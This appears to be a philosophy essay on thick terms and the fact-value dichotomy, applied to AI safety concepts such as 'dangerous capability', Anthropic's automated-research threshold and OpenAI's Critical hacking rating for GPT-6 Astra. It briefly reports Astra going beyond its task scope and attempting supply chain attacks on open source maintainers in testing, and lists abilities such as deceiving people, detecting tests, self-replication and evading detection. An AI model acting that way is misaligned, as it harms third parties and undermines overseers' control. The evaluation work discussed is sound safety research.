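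Väyrynen's view is the most encouraging for her in one respect. If the criticism isn't part of the meaning of "selfish", then sorting acts into selfish and unselfish is already a factual exercise, whatever people feel about the result. (This would not hold for every thick term, since he can allow that a word such as "courageous" includes a judgment about worthwhile goals in its description.) But what counts as selfish may still depend on the context in ways that no neutral definition captures, so she might have to keep using the word itself. And her readers will hear a criticism of the people in the office even if she tells them she intends none.

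## Putnam's argument against a dichotomy of facts and values

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam used words like "cruel" to argue against the fact-value dichotomy as a whole, which goes well beyond the question of whether such words have separable components. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2002), he argued that nobody has ever had a good reason to accept the dichotomy or to think that people can reason only about facts.

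Putnam was thinking mainly of economics. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins had persuaded most economists to keep ethics out of their subject. Robbins thought that science can often help when people disagree about means, but that when they disagree about ends, "it is a case of thy blood or mine". Economists advise governments, so Putnam thought that lives could depend on whether Robbins was right.

The book contains three arguments, about what philosophers have meant by "fact", how scientists choose between theories, and how people use words like "cruel". A reader can accept some of them and reject others.

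### What the positivists meant by a fact

The dichotomy owed most of its influence to the logical positivists, a movement that grew out of a circle of philosophers in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s. They recognized two kinds of meaningful statement. Analytic statements, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", are true because of what their words mean, and the positivists included all of mathematics among them. Factual statements are ones that observation can support or refute. Ethical statements were neither, so Rudolf Carnap, a leading positivist, called them nonsense, meaning that they can stir feelings but can't convey knowledge.

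The exclusion of ethics therefore depended on the test for what counts as a fact. Putnam traces this test to Hume, for whom a fact was roughly something the senses could register. A person can picture an apple but not the wrongness of ingratitude, so Hume concluded that this wrongness was not a fact. He used the same reasoning to deny that anyone perceives one event causing another. Putnam notes that many people accept the conclusion about ethics but reject the one about causes. As late as 1928, Carnap held that people could translate every factual statement into statements about their own sense experiences.

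Physics made this view very hard to keep. By 1909, Jean Perrin's experiments had convinced nearly all working physicists that atoms were real, yet nobody can see an electron. Either talk of electrons was nonsense too, or the test for nonsense was wrong. By 1938 Carnap had decided that the test was wrong, and he accepted terms such as "electron" and "charge" without definitions, as long as the theory as a whole helped people predict their experiences. But if only whole theories are tested against observation, a single value judgment can no longer be dismissed as nonsense for failing the test.

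In 1951 W. V. Quine attacked the other half of the scheme, arguing that nobody can sort the sentences of science neatly into those true by convention and those true because of the facts. He later described our inherited beliefs as a gray fabric, "black with fact and white with convention". The economist and philosopher Vivian Walsh added that the positivists could no longer rule out that the fabric was also red with values.

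This seems to me a good argument against the positivists, but the dichotomy could still be true even if their argument for it fails. Putnam knew that later philosophers had defended the dichotomy, or something like it, on other grounds. Bernard Williams held that only the vocabulary of a perfected physics describes the world as it is apart from any observer. On his account, "Peter is cruel" can be true, but only from within some perspective. But "grass is green" is then also true only from within a perspective, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use this account to separate facts from values. Walsh remarked that economists can hardly ignore a shade of green that customers refuse to buy. Nearly everything that social scientists measure would depend on a perspective, as cruelty does.

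### Simplicity and coherence as values

Scientists often have to choose between theories before any observation can distinguish between them. Putnam's example is Einstein's theory of gravitation and a rival that Alfred North Whitehead published in 1922. Both theories agreed with special relativity and predicted the bending of light by gravity and the orbits of Mercury and the Moon. Physicists accepted Einstein's theory and rejected Whitehead's some fifty years before anyone thought of an observation that could tell the two apart.

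Scientists choosing between theories have had to rely on judgments about which was simpler, more coherent or more plausible. Philosophers call simplicity and coherence epistemic values because they guide the pursuit of knowledge. They count as values because they bear on what a person ought to believe. Several philosophers tried to show that science could do without such judgments. Carnap tried for years to reduce the choice of theories to an algorithm, but he succeeded only with simple sampling problems, such as estimating the share of red balls in an urn. Karl Popper proposed testing all strongly falsifiable theories and keeping those that survived. His friend Jacob Bronowski objected that scientists encounter too many crazy theories to test them all.

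Putnam uses these failures to argue that the usual arguments against moral objectivity also apply to science. People have no sense organ for detecting either goodness or simplicity, and cultures disagree about what is plausible as well as about what is good. Anyone who thinks that these points make ethics subjective should therefore think the same of physics. Pointing out that simple theories have a good record of turning out true doesn't answer the argument, because people need judgments of coherence and plausibility to work out what that record is.

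Putnam agrees that epistemic values, such as simplicity, answer to different concerns than moral values do, since epistemic values help people to describe the world correctly. He denies that this makes them the only objective values, arguing that mathematics is objective even though it doesn't describe any objects.

A physicist can prefer Einstein's theory for its simplicity without having any view about cruelty or justice. Putnam's argument therefore works against someone who thinks that physics is objective and that no value judgment could be, but not against someone who thinks only that science can be morally neutral. Challenging moral neutrality takes a different argument. Douglas gives one in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, using the consequences of error to show that moral and social values belong even in the internal stages of research.

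Bergström (2002), in *Putnam on the Fact-Value Dichotomy*, raises another objection. Suppose that scientists accept that smoking causes cancer partly because they value coherence. This shows that their acceptance of the claim depends on a value, but it doesn't show that the claim's truth does. If smoking causes cancer, it does so because of how human bodies work, and would do so even if coherence had no value.

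Bergström's objection is correct, and it was a serious one against the books he was answering. His mid-1990s paper was about Putnam's earlier work, which defined truth as what people would be justified in accepting under ideal conditions. Putnam had dropped that definition by 1994. The argument in his 2002 book is mainly about how people justify factual claims, and Bergström grants, at least for the sake of argument, that values play a part in that.

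### "Cruel" in criticism and in history

Putnam's best-known argument starts from two uses of the word "cruel". Someone who tells a parent that their child's teacher is very cruel is criticizing the teacher, and can't simply add "and a very good teacher" without explaining in what respect or on which occasions. But a historian can also use the word to describe a monarch as exceptionally cruel, or to help explain rebellions by saying that a regime's cruelties provoked them.

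Carnap would have had to ask the historian what sort of factual term "cruel" was. It isn't an observation term like "blue" or "hot", which anyone can check by a very simple procedure, or a term like "charge", which physicists introduce through a theory to predict things. If historians can state facts about cruelty, the positivists' list left out at least one kind of factual term.

Hare suggested that the neutral part of "cruel" was something like causing deep suffering. Putnam replied that surgeons before anesthesia caused pain but were not normally being cruel. He also argued that someone who debauches a gifted young person to keep them from fulfilling their talent may be very cruel, even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. He added that "deep suffering" isn't itself neutral, because it means more than "a lot of pain".

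Hare also told a story intended to show that a person can call something rude without condemning it. One boy spits in another's face in class, and the second boy hits him. The teacher says that this was rude, and the boy who threw the punch grins and tells his opponent that he agrees. Putnam replied that the boy may well think there is something wrong with rudeness and also think that the spitter deserved it. People have a reason to say that rudeness is sometimes right because calling an act "rude" normally counts against it, whereas nobody bothers to say that it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant.

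Bergström thinks speakers can still use thick terms neutrally. He says they sometimes use the sentence "John is considerate" to make a purely factual statement, and sometimes also to praise John. A speaker who wants only the factual content can say that John "can be truthfully and neutrally described as being considerate", whether or not that is a good thing.

That sentence seems to withhold the praise, like the one about Isolde's chastity. But it still uses the word "considerate", so it wouldn't help anyone who needed a neutral description of the people the word covers. Putnam had made this complaint years earlier, and Bergström doesn't really answer it. Putnam can allow that the historian isn't condemning anyone, because he claims only, like McDowell, that she couldn't tell cruelty from mere severity without grasping the evaluative point of the word "cruel".

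A better reply for separabilists is to accept both of Putnam's cases and still deny that description and evaluation are inseparable. Putnam thought that attempts to split thick terms had failed, but his cases count mainly against Hare's attempt, in which a neutral description settles by itself which acts are cruel. On an analysis like Burton's, the judgment that an act is bad helps to settle this, which explains why surgeons are not cruel. Calling an act cruel is then neither purely factual nor purely evaluative, so the dichotomy is false of whole statements, but it might still be true of their parts. Putnam needs Inseparability to rule this out, and his examples don't establish it.

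Bergström tries to save the dichotomy even for whole statements. "Bill Clinton is a good president" is partly factual, since it implies that Clinton is a president. Bergström proposes to count any statement with some evaluative content as evaluative, so that no statement is both. This works only because he defines the classes that way. He also doesn't insist that evaluative statements are neither true nor false. He points out that Charles Stevenson, whom Putnam had treated as a model defender of the dichotomy, came to accept that ethical judgments can be true. Bergström ends up defending a dichotomy weak enough that Putnam could accept much of it.

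### What Putnam keeps

Putnam compared the distinction he kept between facts and values to the one between chemical judgments and all others. That distinction is real and sometimes useful, but nothing follows from it about which judgments can be true. He took a similar view of the positivists' analytic statements. He accepted that "all bachelors are unmarried" is true by virtue of its meaning, but thought it was a mistake to assume that every other truth must be either like that or like "robins have feathers", because ordinary distinctions don't apply everywhere.

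Measurement can be useful even if facts and values are entangled. Putnam agreed with the sociologist Max Weber that a scientist's values may decide which question to study but must never dictate the answer. He thought Weber had overlooked that social scientists also describe what they find in ethically colored words. For example, the economist Amartya Sen found that men in China and in the Indian state of Kerala are more likely to survive to old age than African American men, who have much higher incomes. Calling the earlier deaths "premature" implies a view about how long people should live, but changing that view would not change the survival figures. Similarly, someone who chose a test for an AI model because she fears hackers can still miscount the model's successes.

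Even if evaluation helps to determine which acts are cruel, people can still be wrong about cruelty, as someone who calls the surgeon cruel is. Robbins thought that argument must stop where values begin, a view that depends on the dichotomy. Putnam proposed treating moral questions like other questions, by discussing them, trying things out and expecting to be wrong sometimes.

However, entanglement alone doesn't refute someone who thinks that anything goes. A person could agree that facts and values are in the same position and conclude that both are only what a culture accepts, which was roughly Richard Rorty's view. Against Rorty, Putnam needed the further argument that anyone who talks about what "our culture" accepts already assumes some facts about what other people believe.

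### Violence and inflation

In *Fact and Value*, John Dupré (2007) extends the argument to terms scientists define for themselves. He imagines psychologists who define a violent child as one who commits more than five acts of aggression per hour. An expert can then tell Sam's parents that Sam is violent and insist that this is merely a factual observation. Dupré thinks the definition makes the word precise but doesn't remove the evaluation, because people wanted the definition in order to pick out something that worried them. The expert could instead report only that Sam scored 84 on some assertiveness scale, but the parents would then ask whether 84 was high and whether they should do anything about it.

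Values enter the measurement of inflation at a different point. Suppose staple foods become more expensive while air travel becomes cheaper. Economists have to weight these changes, and the obvious method is to use how much people spend on each item. The changes may then cancel out, so that measured inflation is zero even though prices have risen for people too poor to fly. Dupré concludes that the right index depends on its purpose. For instance, an index for protecting the value of pensions should track the prices of what pensioners buy.

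He contrasts this with rape, where a moral judgment helps determine what counts as a case. When people thought that a wife had no right to refuse her husband, they thought it impossible for him to rape her. Dupré thinks that researchers who study forced mating in ducks and claim to have no view about whether rape is wrong have failed to grasp what they are supposed to be investigating.

Like Putnam, Dupré keeps a distinction between the factual and the normative. He allows that much of physics may be free of values, apart from epistemic ones, because most of it doesn't matter to anyone's life. But he calls it "futile" to separate the factual from the normative in much of the rest of science, and not all his examples support this. In his inflation example, two economists with opposed politics who use the same weights and prices will calculate the same rate. Their values matter when they choose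 the weights and when they decide what to do about the result. Inflation therefore seems easier to separate into facts and values than rape, where, as Dupré says, there may be no such neutral step.

In *What Do Economists Analyze and Why* (2005), the economist Partha Dasgupta answers the charge that his profession ignores ethics. He argues from the history of development economics that economists debating social policy speak or write as though they agree on values and differ on the facts. He may be right about many of their disputes, but economists who weigh outcomes the same way have no reason to argue about those weights, so values can go unnoticed in a dispute that looks entirely factual.

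The table below compares what follows from each of three assumptions. The weaker claim, which many separabilists accept, is that evaluation helps determine which cases a thick term covers. If this claim is also false, some neutral description covers exactly the cruel acts, as Hare thought.

| Conclusion | If Putnam is right | If only the weaker claim is right | If neither is right |
|---|---|---|---|
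| People could pick out all the cruel acts without making or imagining any value judgment | No | No | Yes, in principle |
| A researcher can report the description and the evaluation as two separate steps | Only in part | Yes, if Separability is true | Yes |
| Some value judgments are objective | Yes | Left open | Left open |
| Moral values must affect every scientific result | Does not follow | Does not follow | Does not follow |
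| The fact-value distinction is useful for some purposes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A count can be wrong whatever anyone's values are | Yes | Yes | Yes |

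## Dangerous capability

In 2023, 21 researchers, most of them at AI companies, proposed that developers test their most advanced models for "dangerous capabilities" before deciding whether to train or release them (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*). They listed nine things a model might be able to do: hack, deceive people, persuade and manipulate them, devise political strategy, get or build weapons, make long-term plans, develop AI, recognize its own situation (such as whether someone is testing it), and spread copies of itself. They were concerned with extreme harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order.

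The frameworks that companies published from September 2023 on covered only some of the abilities that have been called dangerous. By the spring of 2025, Anthropic had thresholds for weapons and for AI research, and OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. Neither had a threshold for persuasion or political strategy. If neutral facts about each ability explain these choices, "dangerous capability" has a factual component that a laboratory can test for. If explaining the choices requires mentioning what the drafters thought bad, then value judgments help determine what the phrase covers.

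### Capability, propensity, hazard and risk

A model's capability is what it can do when someone prompts it well and gives it suitable tools. Testers try hard to draw out its best performance, since a determined attacker would do the same. So when a model fails a test, it may only be because the tester gave up too early.

Propensity is what the model tends to do, and Shevlane and colleagues wanted it tested separately from capability. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes independent tests in which the OpenAI model went beyond the scope of its task. A model that could do the same things but never did would have the same capability and a better propensity.

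A hazard is anything that could cause harm, and risk is how likely and how severe that harm would be. Safeguards can lower the risk even as the underlying capability grows. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra is more capable at hacking than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol.

Whether a model's capability is dangerous depends partly on the model's surroundings. The same hacking skill, for example, is less of a hazard when most networks are well protected. Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, "assuming misuse and/or misalignment". (Misalignment means that the model pursues goals its developers did not intend.) This assumption simplifies the assessment by removing the need to estimate the likelihood of misuse,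 but the assessment still depends on the state of the world's defenses.

### Whether an outsider could predict the list

To test the phrase, suppose that McDowell's outsider understands computers, biology and politics, but doesn't care about deaths, damage or upheaval and doesn't try to understand why other people do. She studies the 2023 list and the early frameworks, then has to predict which abilities companies will add to their frameworks or remove from them.

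She would usually be right about weapons and most kinds of hacking. The abilities in these examples could all obviously lead to a great many deaths or very large losses, and she can count those even if she doesn't care about them. If a model learned to shut down power grids, she would expect companies to list that ability.

The outsider would have more trouble predicting the omissions. Shevlane and colleagues left out "generically useful" abilities such as browsing the internet and understanding text, although these help attackers too. But they included long-term planning, which is useful for nearly everything. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to replicate itself as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. It had used the trigger as a stopgap while it worked out the threats, and had come to think that the ability, at the level it first chose, didn't call for such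 safeguards. Knowing everything about self-replication would not have been enough for the outsider to predict this change.

But most people who care about the harms would not have predicted it either. Companies with similar worries have drawn up different lists, partly because they disagree about the facts and about what they can test. So the outsider's mistakes don't show that value judgments determine which capabilities count as dangerous. The person Hare imagined, who knows what others value without valuing it, would probably predict the lists about as well as an insider.

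### The comparison with "poisonous"

Someone who wants to argue that "dangerous capability" is not an evaluative phrase can compare it to the word "poisonous", which refers to harm but seems to be a plain description. A substance is poisonous if a small amount of it makes people ill or kills them. A doctor, a murderer and a rat catcher can agree about which substances are poisonous, even though they want different things from them. "It's poisonous, which is just what I was hoping for" is a natural remark, whereas "That was cruel, and not bad in any way" sounds like a contradiction.

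On this view, to call a capability dangerous is to say that it can bring about certain outcomes if someone misuses the model or the model misbehaves. People happen to dislike these outcomes, which is why they coined the phrase, designed the tests and wrote rules around them, but their dislike plays no part in determining which capabilities the phrase covers. A terrorist choosing a model would read the same test results as a regulator and pick out the same capabilities. The word "dangerous" doesn't have to express disapproval either, since a general can call a new weapon dangerous and mean it as praise.

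The comparison also explains some apparent counterexamples. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not to people, and a capability can likewise be dangerous to banks but not to farmers. People don't call water poisonous, because it takes so much to kill someone. Perhaps browsing the internet is similar, since it contributes to many harms but adds little to any of them. This would explain, without appealing to values, why Shevlane and colleagues left it out. Toxicologists report the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, and other people can then decide which doses to worry about. Weber made a similar point about social science, where he thought researchers' values guide which questions they ask but don't determine the answers.

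If this is right, Hare's account fits "dangerous capability" much better than it fits "cruel". A neutral description would cover exactly the dangerous capabilities, and a laboratory could test which capabilities fit it. Shevlane and colleagues' proposal supports this reading, since whether a set of abilities would be enough to cause tens of thousands of deaths is a question about causes.

### Abilities that help defenders as well as attackers

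Many cancer drugs are poisonous, and saving lives doesn't make them less so. By the same reasoning, a model that can find and exploit software flaws has a dangerous capability no matter how many defenders rely on it. AI Village's point that this ability is "not inherently offensive" would then be true but irrelevant to whether the ability is dangerous.

Companies have counted a capability's benefits to defenders as a reason not to list it as dangerous, although a drug's benefits to patients are never a reason not to call it poisonous. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set a threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction, partly because Anthropic saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". Anthropic set no threshold for hacking, noting that similar abilities might turn out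 to be useful for defense, but promised to keep the matter under review.

One could defend the comparison as Anthropic's estimate of net harm, which is a factual matter as long as the harms and benefits come in the same units, such as attacks enabled and attacks prevented. But if a few hospitals suffer worse attacks while millions of people get slightly safer phones, someone has to decide how much each counts, as economists do when they combine food prices and air fares in one index.

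The defender can also say that setting a threshold is separate from calling an ability dangerous. Anthropic defined a capability threshold as a level of ability that signals both a "meaningful increase in the level of risk" and a "corresponding need to upgrade the safeguards". This is close to Williams's description of a thick concept as both guided by the world and guiding action. But Anthropic numbered the two parts, and a reader can accept the claim about risk while rejecting the claim about what to do. The comparison with "poisonous" applies at most to the claim about risk.

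### Harms that not everyone regards as harms

Political power is a harder case. Shevlane and colleagues listed the planning skill needed to gain and exercise political influence as a dangerous capability, and counted the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments among the extreme harms. But the same skill could help a banned opposition bring down a dictator, or help the dictator crush the opposition. People who agree about every consequence can still disagree about which outcome is the harm.

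The ability to shift political power can be described neutrally as dangerous to whoever holds power now, just as chocolate is dangerous to dogs, but this description covers far too much. The printing press, mass literacy and votes for women all shifted political power on a huge scale, and no company would list a model's ability to teach people to read as a dangerous capability. Narrowing the description to the dangerous shifts requires a view about who ought to have power and how they may get it. Elstein and Hurka's analysis of courage has the same structure, because it puts a judgment about worthwhile goals inside the description.

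Another response is to count only the deaths and damage that a sudden shift in power might cause, for instance by starting a war. This makes the test factual again, but it leaves out a permanent seizure of power without bloodshed, one of the outcomes that people who fear concentrated control most want to prevent.

The comparison with "poisonous" therefore works where people already agree about what counts as harm, as nearly everyone does about mass death. Where they disagree, a neutral description either covers too many abilities or misses some that people had in mind.

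### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for AI that automates AI research several times and published its reasons. It introduced the threshold in October 2024 and split it into two levels in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from March 2025. The lower level was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. The higher level was a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which Anthropic defined using effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method.

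Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It reached this figure by multiplying three yearly growth factors: 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training. The last factor was an informal guess. At this rate, two years of progress in one year would mean roughly 1,000-fold growth (35 times 35).

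The lower level soon became hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached it, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, the determination rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Two weeks after announcing the determination, Anthropic published version 3.0, which had no entry-level threshold.

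Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defined the higher level more simply, as a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress, because research also needs things like computing power. Version 3.1 chose the rate of progress. It also replaced the historical comparison with a hypothetical one, based on how fast AI would be improving without significant help from AI.

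That raised a further problem, because AI can double the rate of progress compared with what it would otherwise have been even when progress has not sped up. Suppose that capabilities once rose by 10 points a year, and that they would now rise by only 5 without help from AI but still rise by 10 with it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) excludes this case by also requiring double the fastest sustained rate ever observed without significant AI help, which in this example would be 20 points a year.

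| Version | What has to double | Compared with | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Progress in the effective compute of the world's most capable model | The average for 2018–2024 | None stated |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | "AI progress" | 2018–2024 | A model could bring the doubling about |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Progress in AI's overall capabilities | The rate expected without significant AI help | Automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and the trend "could lead" to more acceleration |
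| 3.4 (July 2026) | Progress in AI's overall capabilities | That expected rate, and the fastest sustained rate observed without such help | Automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and the trend "seems likely to lead" to more acceleration |

Since version 3.1, models have also reached the threshold if they could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. In the notes to version 3.4, Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement" (AI that builds better AI, which builds better AI still) and that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

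### Two readings of the revisions

On one reading, an evaluative point guided the description all along. Somebody raised the case of steady progress, Anthropic decided that it shouldn't count, and the company then changed the wording to fit. It said it wanted the wording to reflect its "underlying intent" and to "better track the threat model of concern". People who apply a thick word by grasping its point are supposed to be able to tell that a new case doesn't belong before they have a definition that excludes it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment, Mowshowitz likewise expects any leading laboratory to change a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects the laboratory to act as though a model had crossed the threshold if the model stays below it but is obviously risky in the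 way the rules tried to measure.

On the other reading, Anthropic was improving a forecast. Weather services also change their warning signs when a sign keeps appearing without a storm, and this doesn't make "storm" an evaluative word. Anthropic's reason for excluding steady progress was a prediction, and the company did not say that steady progress would be less bad. If other factors keep slowing research as fast as AI speeds it up, there may be good grounds for expecting the trend to continue without accelerating.

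One can also describe recursive self-improvement without condemning it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says it could bring "enormous good" and might also increase the risk of people losing control. Someone who wants it could apply version 3.4 just as well as someone who fears it. Anthropic also reported on the threshold in the prospectus for its share offering, and some readers presumably saw the news as a reason to buy.

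The second reading fits the published reasons better, at least for the July revision. But it explains only how Anthropic tried to predict recursive self-improvement, not why it chose to predict that. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has described the threshold as covering research where fast progress could threaten international security or rapidly disrupt the balance of power. Suppose AI progress slows everywhere except at one company, which keeps up the old pace by using its own models and pulls further ahead each year. This isn't dramatic acceleration under version 3.4, but anyone who mainly fears concentrated power would call it dangerous. Choosing one warning sign over another on these grounds is a decision about which harm matters more.

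A less charitable explanation is that Anthropic wanted to make the threshold harder to reach, and the July wording did make it harder. But in November the company declared that it had reached the threshold. This is some evidence against that explanation, but not decisive, because by then reaching a threshold no longer implied a pause. According to Williams and Freund, the company commits at this threshold to pursue the relevant goals in its own safety roadmap, which include keeping detailed logs of AI development and using AI to search them for problems.

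### Deciding whether progress had doubled

The dispute that followed was almost entirely about how much the pace had increased. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had not yet doubled, though SiliconANGLE noted that the company was less confident of this than before. The unpublished version of the report expressed even less confidence. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it put the central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which had access to this version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

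In November METR published an assessment of acceleration at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold of two is well inside that range. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from its public version and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed it by mid-July.

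The participants in this exchange disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, and in part about how much evidence words like "plausible" and "expect" require. None of them needed to argue about whether faster AI research would be bad. This supports the view that the threshold has a factual core, although outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" in any case.

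Crossing the threshold also did not necessarily make a model dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. The two judgments were compatible because the review treated the threshold as an early warning.

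Anthropic widened this gap on November 10, when it declared that it had reached a capability threshold without having identified a model with the capability. Zinner reports that the company based the declaration on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Anthropic had introduced the threshold in October 2024 as a description of what an AI system could do, but the declaration treated it as a forecast about a company's research.

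### OpenAI's criteria and the removal of persuasion

OpenAI has published general criteria for deciding which capabilities to track. Under the version of its Preparedness Framework from April 2025, a capability qualifies if it meets five conditions:

- There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the capability with tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
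- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm would be new, in that people couldn't have brought it about in the same way with earlier tools.
- The harm would be immediate, or nobody could remedy it.

An outsider who knew these criteria could apply most of them without caring about the harms. But the requirement that a capability be measurable has nothing to do with danger. A poison that no laboratory can detect is still poisonous, and arguably more dangerous for being undetectable. The requirement makes sense for a testing program, since a threshold is useless if nobody can check it. It also means that a capability's absence from OpenAI's list is no evidence that the capability is safe.

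The framework's first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and autonomy, but the 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by other means, including limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of people who misuse them. It did not claim that persuasion was harmless. Anthropic had left persuasion out of its thresholds a few weeks earlier, for a different reason. In a footnote to version 2.1, it acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models but said it did not yet understand the ability well enough to make commitments about it.

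Measurability alone is unlikely to explain OpenAI's decision, because the company had been measuring persuasion. In one test, human raters compared its models' arguments with those people had posted on a Reddit forum for changing each other's minds. The conditions about harm fit the decision better. A model that gradually shifts public opinion may kill nobody and cause no loss that appears in economic statistics, and voters may be able to correct the result at the next election. Someone who thinks manipulating an electorate is a severe harm in itself would have written these conditions differently, even if they agreed with OpenAI about what models can do.

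OpenAI sets two levels for the capabilities it tracks. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and requires safeguards before release. Critical capability could create new routes to severe harm and requires safeguards during development as well. Each level therefore combines a description of what a model can do with a requirement for safeguards, though OpenAI writes separate descriptions for each field.

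### The "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI defines two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in hacking. The model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help. Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. While still preparing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It then released Astra with that rating, the first of its models to receive it for hacking.

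AISI's December 2026 test bears mainly on the second route. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated network in every run, at a median cost of $168 per run, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. Both models did original security research along the way. The success counts and the cost don't depend on anyone's values, but the test took place under special conditions. Safeguards were missing, no defenders were at work on the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had planned.

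Going from the count to a Critical rating, as AISI did for both models, requires deciding whether a network that nobody is guarding is a "hardened target". The network had strong protections, and OpenAI's wording for the second route doesn't require the target to be a real system. But the absence of defenders matters because, when somebody is watching, a model presumably needs to evade detection more than anything else, and AISI's test required little evasion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, found that on individual tasks Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in finding and exploiting flaws (100% against 85%) but about the same in evasion (52% against 51%).

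Irregular also judged that the abilities it saw could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems" but did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The apparent conflict with the rating may be due to the difference between "hardened" and "fully hardened". "Hardened" is a vague word, like "tall", and OpenAI could make it precise by listing the protections a target must have. People who disagree about whether anyone should build such models could accept the same list.

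The rating does not imply that releasing Astra was wrong, or that the public faced any particular level of risk. OpenAI released the model with safeguards that AISI had removed for its test, so the test could show what the model could do but not how often an ordinary user would get it to do so. An intelligence agency choosing a hacking tool could apply OpenAI's definition and would rate Astra Critical, just as a regulator does.

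## Meaningful uplift

OpenAI's Critical level for hacking describes what a model can do without human help. Its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons depends on what people can do, because the worry is that a model might help somebody who would otherwise fail. Uplift is the size of that help. Calculating it requires comparing the success rates of people with and without the model, and somebody has to decide what the people without it may use instead.

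The word "uplift" is neutral, since a model can give uplift to a student learning to weld as well as to a would-be poisoner. The evaluation in "meaningful uplift" is mostly in "meaningful", so the phrase can mostly be separated into a description and a value judgment, as "expensive wine" can. But choosing the baseline for measuring uplift can also involve a value judgment, before anyone asks whether the uplift is meaningful.

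### Differences and ratios

Suppose 2% of novices succeed at a task without a model and 8% succeed with it. The absolute uplift is the difference, 6 percentage points. The relative uplift is the ratio, 4.

The ratio of success rates and the difference between them can rank models in opposite orders. A model that raises success from 0.1% to 1% has a ratio of 10 but adds less than one success per hundred attempts. A model that raises success from 40% to 60% has a ratio of 1.5 but adds 20 successes per hundred. Someone who wants to know how many more attackers will succeed needs the difference, along with an estimate of how many people will try. The ratio is more useful to someone who doesn't trust the success rates in a test but expects the model to multiply the real ones by about the same factor.

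The success rate without the model limits both measures. If 25% of people succeed without it, no model can do better than a ratio of 4 or a gain of 75 percentage points. There was little room for a model to help in a laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran with eight people in 2024. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the pilot showed no uplift, but that everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet.

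A ratio for one step also differs from a ratio for a whole project. If a project has three independent steps and a model multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.5, it multiplies the chance of finishing by about 3.4.

This arithmetic doesn't show whether an uplift is "meaningful", "significant" or "substantial", because somebody has to decide how large a gain matters, and that depends on the task. Hardly anyone would restrict a model for raising an exam pass rate by one percentage point, but one more success per hundred attempts at starting a pandemic would be a catastrophe.

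### Statistical significance and practical importance

"Significant" also has a technical meaning. A difference between two groups is statistically significant if one at least that large would rarely occur by chance (usually less than 5% of the time) when the model has no effect. Whether a result passes this test is a fact about the data and the chosen error rate, and people who otherwise disagree can check it.

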